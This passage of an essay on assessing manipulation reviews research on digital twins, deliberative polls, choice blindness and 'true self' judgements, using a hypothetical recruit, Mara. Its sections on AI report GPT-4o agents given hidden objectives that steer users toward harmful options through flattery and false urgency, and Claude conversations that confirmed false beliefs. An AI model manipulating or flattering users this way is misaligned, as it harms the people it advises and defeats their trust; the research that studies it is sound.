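He therefore proposes to automate most of the work with "defensive systems", AI systems trained to detect and counteract misleading output from other AI systems. Such a system would add context to individual statements and flag models or organisations that regularly mislead people. To train it, developers would first observe what people believe and choose after sustained inquiry, then reward the system for comments that lead other people to the same beliefs and choices. They would have to run this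 expensive study only once for each generation of AI. A cheaper option is to have human evaluators look into a statement themselves and then rate how helpful the system's comment was.

Automation would remove much of the cost but makes steering a bigger concern, because one training process would affect the context that everybody sees. Tarsney would want very strong assurance of political neutrality before any law required such systems, and suggests taking the human feedback from a random sample of the population. This would stop one faction from doing all the judging, but somebody would still have to choose the information the sample reads, and random sampling doesn't make that information neutral. A system trained on the conclusions most people reach may also give Mara the wrong context if she would reach a different one.

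### Comparing chatbots with a deliberating public

One way to save money is to use records of people who have already deliberated. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The change in their views indicates what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

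Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with between 393 and 962 participants each. The polls covered 65 policy proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans online and asked for their views on one group of these proposals. Each participant talked to one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers asked three quarters of the participants to discuss the proposals and the rest, a control group, to talk about travel. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and in the main condition they told them only not to reveal which model they were.

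The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of this movement may be the ordinary inconsistency that Park and colleagues found in repeated surveys.

The main result is that proposals which gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations, for the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, so discussing the proposals, and not just using a chatbot, seems to have caused it. The association also held within groups defined by political party or initial opinion. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's views, though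 participants enjoyed some models much more than others.

Deliberation in the polls brought participants' views closer together, whereas the spread of views increased slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations. This may be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

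These results are mildly reassuring about the models' overall influence, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model manipulated any particular person. The analysis compares average changes across proposals, so a chatbot could match the polls while pushing many individuals away from what they would conclude after deliberating. It could also match them by lying, as long as the lies pushed people in the same direction as the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that very different processes can produce similar changes, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

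The standard can also penalise a good influence. If a model gives people accurate information that the organisers of a poll left out, opinion may move in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large divergence separately. They concede that experts have to choose the briefing materials and that no choice is free of bias. The data also go out of date, so they excluded immigration and other issues.

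Mara's case has no comparable standard. She is deciding what to do with her own life, and the average opinion of several hundred well-briefed strangers on whether to join a religious community wouldn't settle that, even if they had all deliberated perfectly.

### Simulating a particular person

Researchers can simulate a real person by giving a language model detailed information about them and asking it to answer questions as they would. Such a simulation, often called a digital twin, is meant to give Mara's own answer, or something close to it. Researchers could consult it thousands of times at little expense, and could tell it to answer as though she had never met a recruiter.

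The most encouraging results come from Park and colleagues, in a version of their study updated in November 2026. An AI interviewer talked to each of the 1,052 participants for two hours, and they also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers then tested how often simulations gave the same answers as the real person to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

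| Basis of the prediction | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| A model also trained on other participants' self-reports and answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The best simulation is only about four points less accurate than the person's own earlier answers. An earlier version of this study is the source of a well-known figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, explains that this means the simulation was 85% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers, not that 85% of its answers were correct. However, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games played for real money, so a simulation can predict people's stated attitudes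 well without predicting their choices any better.

Other tests have had worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close a twin's answer was to the person's on the scale used. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations based on demographic facts alone and 0.629 for random answers.

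The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, such as predicting who would like something more than others did, but the correlation with the real answers still averaged only 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried newer underlying models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. These studies included new and unusual questions, as a question about Mara's recruiter would be, whereas Park and colleagues tested a standard survey. This may explain part of the difference in results.

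Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show that a set of twins can get the average right while failing to distinguish between individuals. They reanalysed classic experiments with the same kind of twins. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. The effect was fairly similar in size, at 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins. But within each condition, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' answers would have matched about as well if they had been shuffled among the participants in that condition. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The four types of trainee raised the same problem, but it is easier to overlook here because the simulation produces an answer for each individual,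 even though that answer may contain almost no information about them.

The people a recruiter can most easily influence may also be the hardest to simulate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read people's Facebook posts and then fill in a personality questionnaire for them. The models, older ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, did better with people near the middle of each scale. For people with very high or low scores, they often gave answers near the middle. If Mara was unusually lonely or trusting in January, this kind of simulation might miss the trait that mattered most.

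### Accuracy about a self who never existed

Researchers could score all these simulations because the real person had answered the same questions. Nobody can do this for a simulation of the Mara who never met the recruiter. The simulation method's accuracy on surveys is evidence about her only if it works as well for her as for people whose answers can be checked.

Researchers could test the assumption for that Mara. Suppose they interview several hundred trainees in January and assign a random half to meet recruiters. They build a simulation of each trainee from the January interview alone and use it to predict what the trainee would say in July without any talks. They then check the predictions against the July answers of the half who had no talks. Because the two halves were alike at the start, the accuracy in that half is a fair estimate of how accurately the simulations predict what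 the other half would have said without the talks. The unexposed trainees' answers could also help to train the model, as other participants' answers did in Park and colleagues' best simulation.

The interview has to take place before the influence. If someone builds the simulation from an interview with Mara in July and tells it to forget the recruiter, it may still answer with the values he left her with. If someone simulates both the January Mara and the July Mara, the difference between them may come from the simulation. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were more accurate for people who attended religious services moderately often, so they might represent Mara better before her conversion than after it. The twins were also less accurate on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others, and whether one minds being manipulated is probably such a question.

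Predicting an informed Mara requires simulating how a person changes when they learn more. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues used six recent models, including two versions of GPT-6, to simulate 498 respondents from the survey that preceded the poll. Among real panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they studied the issue, and was 59.2% after they deliberated. Initial support among the simulated respondents ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. Reading a summary of the arguments lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. After simulated debates, a majority of the simulated respondents in every model favored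 stopping construction.

The simulated debate itself made little difference to the results. Support ended up at similar levels when each simulated person spoke alone, without seeing what the others said. The test was hard because the models had only five facts about each respondent, such as age and occupation, and the simulated debates were much thinner than the real three-day session. Better information might improve the simulations, but these results show that a convincing discussion among simulated people is no evidence that the real people would have changed their minds in the same way.

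They also show how easily someone could steer a simulated verdict. Jang and colleagues gave the simulated respondents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. When they presented the argument as the respondent's own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% switched sides, depending on the model. Far fewer switched when they attributed it to another participant. An assessor who wanted a simulated Mara to forgive the recruiter could present the case for forgiving him as something she had said earlier. If that failed, the assessor could change the wording and rerun the simulation until she forgave him.

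Even an honest assessor can't check a simulation of Mara as a sceptic, or as someone who grew up in another family. Researchers can leave trainees alone for six months, but they can't give anyone a different childhood. They could test how well the simulation predicts sceptical trainees, but those are other people, and the question is what Mara would think if she were more like them. A language model will produce an answer in her voice for any upbringing the assessor describes, even if there is no fact about what she would have said.

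## How well people know what they would otherwise have thought

An assessor can ask Mara herself what she would think of the community if she had never met the recruiter, instead of simulating her. This takes almost no effort, and nobody else knows as much about her. But she has to imagine the six months without him, and she may imagine them wrongly.

### Two ways of asking

The obvious approach is to ask the recruiter whether she changed her mind. Pollsters often ask questions like this. During Alabama's 2017 US Senate election, the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, was accused of sexual misconduct against four underage girls. A polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Among evangelical Christians, more people said "more likely" than "less likely".

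Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, doubt that the allegations had won anyone over. They think these voters were saying that they supported Moore anyway. Psychologists call this response substitution, answering a different question from the one asked. Someone who liked a restaurant's service but hated the food may rate the service "terrible" because they want to complain about the food. Similarly, if Mara says the recruiter didn't change her mind, she may only mean that her faith is sincere.

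To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock asked some people for their overall opinion before asking how a piece of information had changed it. These people were 10 percentage points less likely to report any change, presumably because they had already said what they wanted to say.

Graham and Coppock propose asking two questions instead of asking people how information changed their opinion. The researcher reminds people of the information and asks for their present opinion, then asks how they would have answered if they hadn't known it. The difference between the answers is the reported effect. This is easier than the usual question, which requires people to work out both opinions and compare them at once.

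In December 2019 they tried this on the impeachment of Donald Trump, who had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. The 4,034 respondents rated their support for impeachment from 1 to 7, then rated it again while imagining that they didn't know about Ukraine. 72% gave the same answer both times. Their actual ratings averaged 0.16 points higher than their imagined ones, and every partisan group except strong Republicans reported a small but statistically significant increase.

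These figures describe how much people believe the news about Ukraine influenced them. If *Y*(1) is a person's opinion after hearing about Ukraine and *Y*(0) is the opinion they would have held otherwise, the true effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). The survey measures *Y*(1) but has only the person's guess at *Y*(0). For example, someone who rates their support at 6 might be convinced they would have said 6 without the news, when they would have said 3. The news moved them three points, but they report no change. So 72% is the share of people who believed that Ukraine made no difference to them, and we can't tell from the survey how many of them were right.

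### Checking the guesses against experiments

Graham and Coppock could check people's guesses when the information was less widely known. They chose ten facts that respondents had probably never come across. They showed each fact to one random group, withheld it from another, and asked both groups for their opinions. The difference between the two groups' average opinions was the benchmark. Then people in each group guessed how they would have answered if they had been in the other group. Graham and Coppock asked another random group the usual question about change.

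One of the facts was that a fellow legislator had accused Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, of making inappropriate sexual comments. Respondents rated how likely they would be to vote for him against a moderate Democrat, on a seven-point scale:

| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question about change | 87% "less likely" | 57% "no change" |
| Guesses about the other position | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |
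| Randomised experiment | +0.02 points | −2.01 points |

In the experiment, the accusation reduced support for Cornish among Republicans but had little effect among Democrats, who probably had little support to withdraw from a conservative Republican. Answers to the usual question suggested the reverse. People's guesses correctly put the bigger loss among Republicans, but understated it by almost a point and overstated the loss among Democrats by half a point.

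Ten facts and two parties gave 20 such comparisons. Answers to the usual question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, about what chance would produce. The guesses gave the wrong direction in three, where neither the guesses nor the experiment showed an effect clearly different from zero. The size of the guessed effect differed significantly from the experimental result in six comparisons.

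Graham and Coppock also compared each group's guesses with the other group's real answers. For instance, they took the answers that people who had read the accusation thought they would have given without it, and compared them with the answers of people who hadn't read it. The difference was statistically significant in 12 of 40 such comparisons. The guesses in the other 28 weren't necessarily accurate. Eight of the ten facts came from a survey of only 417 people, where an error of half a point is hard to tell from chance. And since these are group averages, individual errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

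The second way of asking is clearly better, but the respondents only had to set aside one fact they had read a few minutes earlier. Mara has to set aside half a year of conversation, which may have changed the values she would use to imagine her other life. These experiments give no reason to think anyone can do that.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

Mara might find it easier to remember what she thought in January than to imagine what she would otherwise think now, but memory can also be biased. Graham and Coppock cite several studies that followed people over time and found that they remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If Mara feels at home in the chapel, she may remember always being drawn to prayer and conclude that the recruiter changed very little.

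People also tend to exaggerate how much their own personalities have improved. Graham and Coppock cite studies of this, including Conway and Ross's 1984 "Getting what you want by revising what you had". This bias would lead Mara to remember herself as more selfish or more lost than she was, and to credit the recruiter with rescuing her. Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty concluded in a 2012 review that people both miss changes that happened and see changes that didn't.

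An assessor can't correct for a bias without knowing which one it is. A diary from January avoids the problem, as long as Mara reads it before she says what she remembers. Otherwise she may look through it for lines that support her account.

### Defending answers they never gave

People can even fail to recognise opinions they gave a few minutes ago. In the first experiments on this, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it, and participants explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch.

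Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magician's trick to produce the same effect with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half the participants rated general moral principles, and half rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. The experimenters had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements to the first page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

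Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know participants' original answers read transcripts of their explanations. Counting only unanimous ratings, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

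The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to notice a reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely than others to notice.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues describe repeating the trick before Sweden's 2010 election, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Participants gave their views on 12 issues that divided the coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly swapped in a sheet of answers that favoured the other side. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then tallied the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp.

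Many also changed how they planned to vote. On a 100-millimetre line from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, people with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered result. A control group of 47 people with unaltered answers moved 1.7 millimetres. One in ten people with altered answers switched coalitions. Hall and colleagues say that 48% were open to changing sides, but this figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment.

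People in other countries have also failed to notice altered answers, but the alterations haven't always affected how they planned to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the streets of Buenos Aires, 56 participants detected 40% of the altered answers. Online, where 3,106 people finished the survey, participants left 55% of the altered answers unchanged, although the software had moved these answers only just past the middle of the scale. Nobody in the street version switched candidates. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people whose answers were intact, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants in the street said they felt too strongly to vote for the other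 party, or that the questions had missed what their politics was about.

*Depolarizing American voters* describes experiments in which false feedback made people see themselves, at least temporarily, as more open to the other side's candidates. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 participants, in which some of the changes lasted. In the two-session experiment behind *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, people's political opinions were still different about a week later. The difference was largest among those who had been free to explain the altered answers at length, so people seem to partly persuade themselves.

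A recruiter could use this without any sleight of hand. Suppose Mara mentioned in January that she was tired, and the recruiter later told her she had said the hospital made her feel empty. If she accepted his version and began to explain it, she would come up with the reasons herself. When an assessor asked her in July why she left medicine, she would give those reasons, and she might be right that nobody had suggested them to her.

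#### Noticing and saying so

Some researchers now doubt that the participants were blind to the changes. In Argentina, people were less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as unconscious detection. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports that participants' pupils widened when the experimenters had switched their choice, whether or not they reported the switch. On this view, people usually detect the change but hesitate to mention it.

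Participants may have social reasons to hesitate to report a mismatch. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants got hints about how competent the experimenter was. They reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, perhaps because they then blamed the experimenter rather than themselves for the mistake. Not every experiment has found that social pressure matters, and a widening pupil doesn't show that the person consciously knew what was wrong.

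If hesitation is the explanation, people know themselves better than the original experiments suggested. But their reports are no more accurate, because an assessor hears only what people are willing to say. Mara is also likely to defer more to a spiritual guide she admires than to an experimenter she doesn't know. She may have felt several times that the recruiter had her past slightly wrong, and said nothing.

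### Rating a manipulator

Even if Mara can't say what effect the recruiter had, she might be able to tell what sort of influence he was. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial that bears on this. Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions. Some were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and some were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options, one designed to be the best and the others to be harmful, such as a cheap product with a subscription that would eventually push the buyer over budget.

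Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and differed only in their instructions. A neutral agent was instructed to help the user. One manipulative agent had the hidden objective of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. Another had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt trips. At the end, participants commented on their agent in their own words. The researchers counted how many called it helpful and how many mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them.

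| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | | | |
| Shifts to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Participants who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Participants who mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Shifts to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
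| Participants who found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Participants who mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The manipulative agents more than doubled the rate of harmful shifts in financial decisions and more than tripled it in emotional ones. But when participants rated the agents out of ten for soundness, informativeness and how well the advice fitted them personally, no difference between agents was statistically significant. For emotional decisions, the agent with only a hidden objective had the highest average rating on all three, including 7.76 for soundness, compared with 7.18 for the neutral agent.

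The comments were a little more revealing. For financial decisions, significantly fewer people called the agent with the tactics helpful than the neutral one. Across both kinds of decision, about 15% of the people who talked to a manipulative agent (23 of 154) mentioned signs of influence, and more might have if they had been asked directly.

The list of tactics made no difference to how often people shifted to a harmful option. But in the financial scenarios, 11 of 38 people mentioned influence when the agent had the list, compared with 5 of 38 when it didn't. The groups are small, so this difference could be chance. If it isn't, a likely explanation is that people notice tactics they have seen before, whether or not those tactics influence them.

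The decisions were invented, with nothing at stake, and the researchers, not the participants, decided which options were harmful. Sabour and colleagues also compared ratings between groups, so their results don't show whether the people who shifted most also liked their agent most. Participants gave their ratings before learning about the hidden objectives. Asking them again once they knew would have shown whether they minded being treated this way, which is closer to what a test for manipulation needs.

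### Approval before and after acting

People make real decisions with the help of commercial AI systems, and some of them rate the conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

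The study used an AI classifier to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of the conversations. The study covers more than manipulation, because users often asked for answers that carried this kind of risk, and its findings don't depend on the AI having an aim of its own.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users chose to give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation.

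The ratings were different when the transcript showed that the harm had happened. If users had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, approval was well below average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But if users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

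This contrast is easy to overinterpret. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings from those users are unsurprising. The figures leave out people who regretted a message but never came back to say so. The high ratings for false beliefs have a similar problem, because the signs that someone had adopted a belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

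The finding about risk is better supported, because the classifier could identify a risky conversation without evidence of regret or gratitude. Risky conversations had higher ratings than usual, when they should have had lower ones if users disliked this kind of influence at the time. A developer who treated a thumbs up as evidence that nothing was wrong would therefore be misled most often in risky conversations.

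### What to ask Mara

Mara can report what she thinks now, and what the recruiter said and did, much better than what effect he had on her. An assessor should therefore start by asking what she thinks of the community now. Once she has said that she loves it, she has less need to defend it in later answers. The assessor can then ask how she feels about the weeks of silence, which she can answer without working out whether they changed her.

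If the assessor does ask what she would otherwise have thought, it is better to ask about one thing at a time. Graham and Coppock's respondents answered questions similar to "Would you have joined if you had never heard about the clinic?" fairly well, but researchers haven't checked answers to anything like "Who would you be if you had never met him?" Even her answer about the clinic shows only how much she believes it mattered. Researchers could test how far such beliefs can be trusted by putting the same question to trainees in a randomised experiment.

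An assessor can learn more from regret than from contentment, because successful manipulation can also leave a person content. A person who says "it wasn't me" is comparing what she did with values the influence did not change, and she can often point to the message or the evening she regrets.

Asking her will therefore work best for detecting a recent, specific influence that clashes with something she still cares about, such as a guilt trip. It is likely to miss lies she has no reason to check, and advice from someone pleasant with a hidden aim. It may also miss slow changes, because her memory of what she thought in January can change along with her opinions. And if she is pleased with how she has changed, she may see the change as her true self coming out rather than as the recruiter's influence.

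## Whether judgements about the true self are reliable

Mara may say that the recruiter's talks didn't change her but only let out the person she had always been. Her mother may say that the woman in the chapel isn't really Mara. Both are talking about the true self, the psychologists' term for what people take a person to be "deep down". If people could recognise a true self reliably, an assessor could test for manipulation simply by checking whether the talks had brought out Mara's true self or buried it.

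The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *What is my “true self”?* retells a case that the philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote about in 2011. Mark Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure". He was gay himself and constantly fought urges that he regarded as sinful. Many people would have advised him to be true to himself, but it isn't obvious which part of him was his true self.

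They might have meant his desires, which he hadn't chosen and which persisted although he condemned them. Perhaps these desires showed who he was, and his church had taught him to repress it. According to Knobe, this answer is more popular with the general public. Most philosophers have looked to a person's commitments instead. David DeGrazia, for example, wrote that "who we are has everything to do with what we value". On this view, as on Frankfurt's, the real Pierpont is the one who resists the desires.

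Whether the true self lies in a person's desires or values matters for a test of manipulation. Suppose a friend had talked Pierpont out of his faith. The friend freed him if his true self lies in his desires, but turned him against his true self if it lies in his values.

Knobe suspected that most people don't consistently follow either rule, but first judge which sort of life is worth living and then take the true self to be whichever side of the conflict favours that life.

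### Which changes people credit to the true self

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in three studies. In the first, 130 people read short descriptions of people whose behaviour had changed, such as a man who once mistreated ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, or the reverse. Each participant saw four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, like a new preference in computers. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or other people, or from neither. They also rated how far the person was now being true to the deepest part of himself. On both measures, participants connected the true self more with improvements than with deteriorations.

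In the second study, 201 people considered changes that either liberals or conservatives would approve of. Each group was more likely to see a true self emerging when the change fitted its own politics. In the third study, which was close to Pierpont's case, participants read about a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to place the desire in his true self, and conservatives were more likely to place the belief there, although both groups had read the same facts.

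Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. They measured effect size by partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For the difference between good and bad changes, it was 0.20 when participants had to choose a source and 0.22 when they gave ratings, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 in the original studies. The effect is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared.

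The political effect was much larger than before, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. Lee and Feldman had let people call themselves independent instead of making everyone choose a side, which they expected to reduce noise, and this may be part of the reason. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far each change came from something that had always been deep within the person:

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
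|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives disagreed far more about the conservative changes than about the liberal ones. This may be because many conservatives would welcome two of the liberal changes, in which a greedy person became generous and a vandal left abortion clinics alone. One of the conservative changes was from atheism to religion, so two observers with different politics might disagree about whether Mara's conversion brought out her true self, even if both knew her well.

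On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four improvements to the true self, but also 2.14 of the four deteriorations, so the results don't show that people always see the true self as good. When Lee and Feldman let participants rate the true self and the surface self separately, from 0 to 100, the true self scored 68 for improvements and 55 for deteriorations. The surface self scored 47 for both, so these participants attributed bad changes to other people's influence no more than good ones.

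The results also differed between stories in ways the averages don't show. About 77% of participants credited the true self when someone turned away from terrorism, and 46% did so when someone turned towards it. The pattern was reversed in the story about a boss, where 44% credited the true self when the boss changed for the better and 59% did so when the boss changed for the worse.

Lee and Feldman left out the third study, partly because it involved religion, so the experiment most like Pierpont's case still has not been replicated on this scale.

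### Misanthropes and other countries

American volunteers might simply think well of people. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested this in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* by looking for participants who didn't. They gave 280 Americans stories like those in the earlier study. Some participants predicted whether the person in each story would go back to his old behaviour, and others rated how true he was now being to the deepest part of himself. Everyone then filled in a misanthropy questionnaire, with statements about whether other people are fair and trustworthy.

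The more misanthropic people were, the more they expected someone who had improved to relapse, but misanthropy had no detectable effect on judgements about the true self. Even the most misanthropic participants, about 40 people, rated improvements as truer to the self than deteriorations, with averages of 5.92 and 4.10 out of 9. They apparently thought that a reformed bully was being true to himself, even though they expected him to return to bullying soon.

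The phrase "true self" might suggest something good, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a second experiment without it. They described an assassin who is torn about his work. In one version he decides to quit but gives in to the money and kills again. In the other he decides to carry on but gives in to the feeling that killing is wrong. People tend to see weakness of will in the first version but not in the second, apparently because they identify his real self with the part of him drawn to do good. Misanthropes made this distinction as readily as everyone else.

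De Freitas and colleagues also compared the United States with Colombia, Singapore and Russia, where people tend to describe themselves more through their relationships. They confirmed this difference by asking participants to complete the sentence "I am ..." twenty times. In all four countries, participants connected the true self more with good changes than with bad ones, and the gap didn't differ significantly between countries. The partial eta squared for the type of change ranged from 0.27 to 0.38 when participants had to choose a source, and from 0.32 to 0.49 when they gave ratings.

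This is decent evidence that the tendency isn't peculiar to Americans, though it has limits. The participants outside the United States were university students, and in Singapore the researchers excluded 68 of the 170 for failing an attention check. Samples of this size could also miss a modest difference between countries. The idea of a true self may not matter equally everywhere, either. On average, Americans attributed 2.51 of the four improvements to the true self, but Colombians attributed only 1.68 and Singaporeans 1.77, so people in those two countries usually explained even a good change in some other way.

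### Whose values the verdict reports

If observers tend to count whatever they think is good as part of a person's true self, their verdict on Mara partly reflects their own values. Suppose a monk and an atheist surgeon have both read all her messages. The monk says the real Mara has emerged, and the surgeon says the real Mara has disappeared. They agree about what she did and how she feels, but disagree about whether a life of prayer is a good one. The assessor could have asked them that directly.

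This undermines the main reason for consulting versions of Mara, which was to judge the recruiter by her standards rather than somebody else's. An observer who says "that isn't really her" appears to be using Mara's standards but is using their own.

Judgements about the true self also depend on whether people think a change is good, whereas a test for manipulation has to examine how the change came about. If a teacher tricks a student into taking a class that makes her more thoughtful, many people would say that the class brought out her true self. A generous man might become stingy after reading accurate reports about where his donations went. His friends may say that this isn't like him, deep down, although nobody has manipulated him.

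Some of the psychologists who study the true self doubt that it exists. *The True Self*, a research review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, includes the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous. Readers conclude that he has discovered his true nature, although decades of his behaviour suggest otherwise. Jarrett's *There is no such thing as the true self* (2017) explains that the reviewers think such beliefs resist evidence and vary with the observer's values, and that a concept with these two features can't be scientific. They write that it "borders on the superstitious" to believe in authentic parts of the self that can stay hidden indefinitely.

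#### Bias doesn't show that there is nothing to find

A true self might exist even if observers are biased about it, just as there is a fact about who committed a crime even if jurors are kinder to attractive defendants. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post takes roughly this view. Its author argues that a person's true self should be able to include traits nobody admires, such as racism or opportunism, and that the ordinary concept is wrong if it rules this out.

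The author's own proposal is that Pierpont's desires and his convictions both belong to his true self, which is divided. In the same way, a shy person's shyness and longing for company are equally real. This seems more accurate than saying that only one side of Pierpont is his true self. But the author accepts that Pierpont can't work out what to do from such a neutral description of his true self. He also has to judge which parts of himself are worth being faithful to.

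The proposal is no more help to an assessor. If Mara's love of medicine and her attraction to prayer were both real before she met the recruiter, he could have strengthened either one, honestly or by manipulation, and the result would still have been part of her. The reply therefore answers the objection that the true self doesn't exist, but gives no way to use the true self to detect manipulation.

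#### People may know their own true selves better

In most of these experiments, participants judge strangers in very short stories. Mara knows far more about herself than a participant knows about a man described in two sentences, so her judgement about her own true self might be more reliable than anyone else's.

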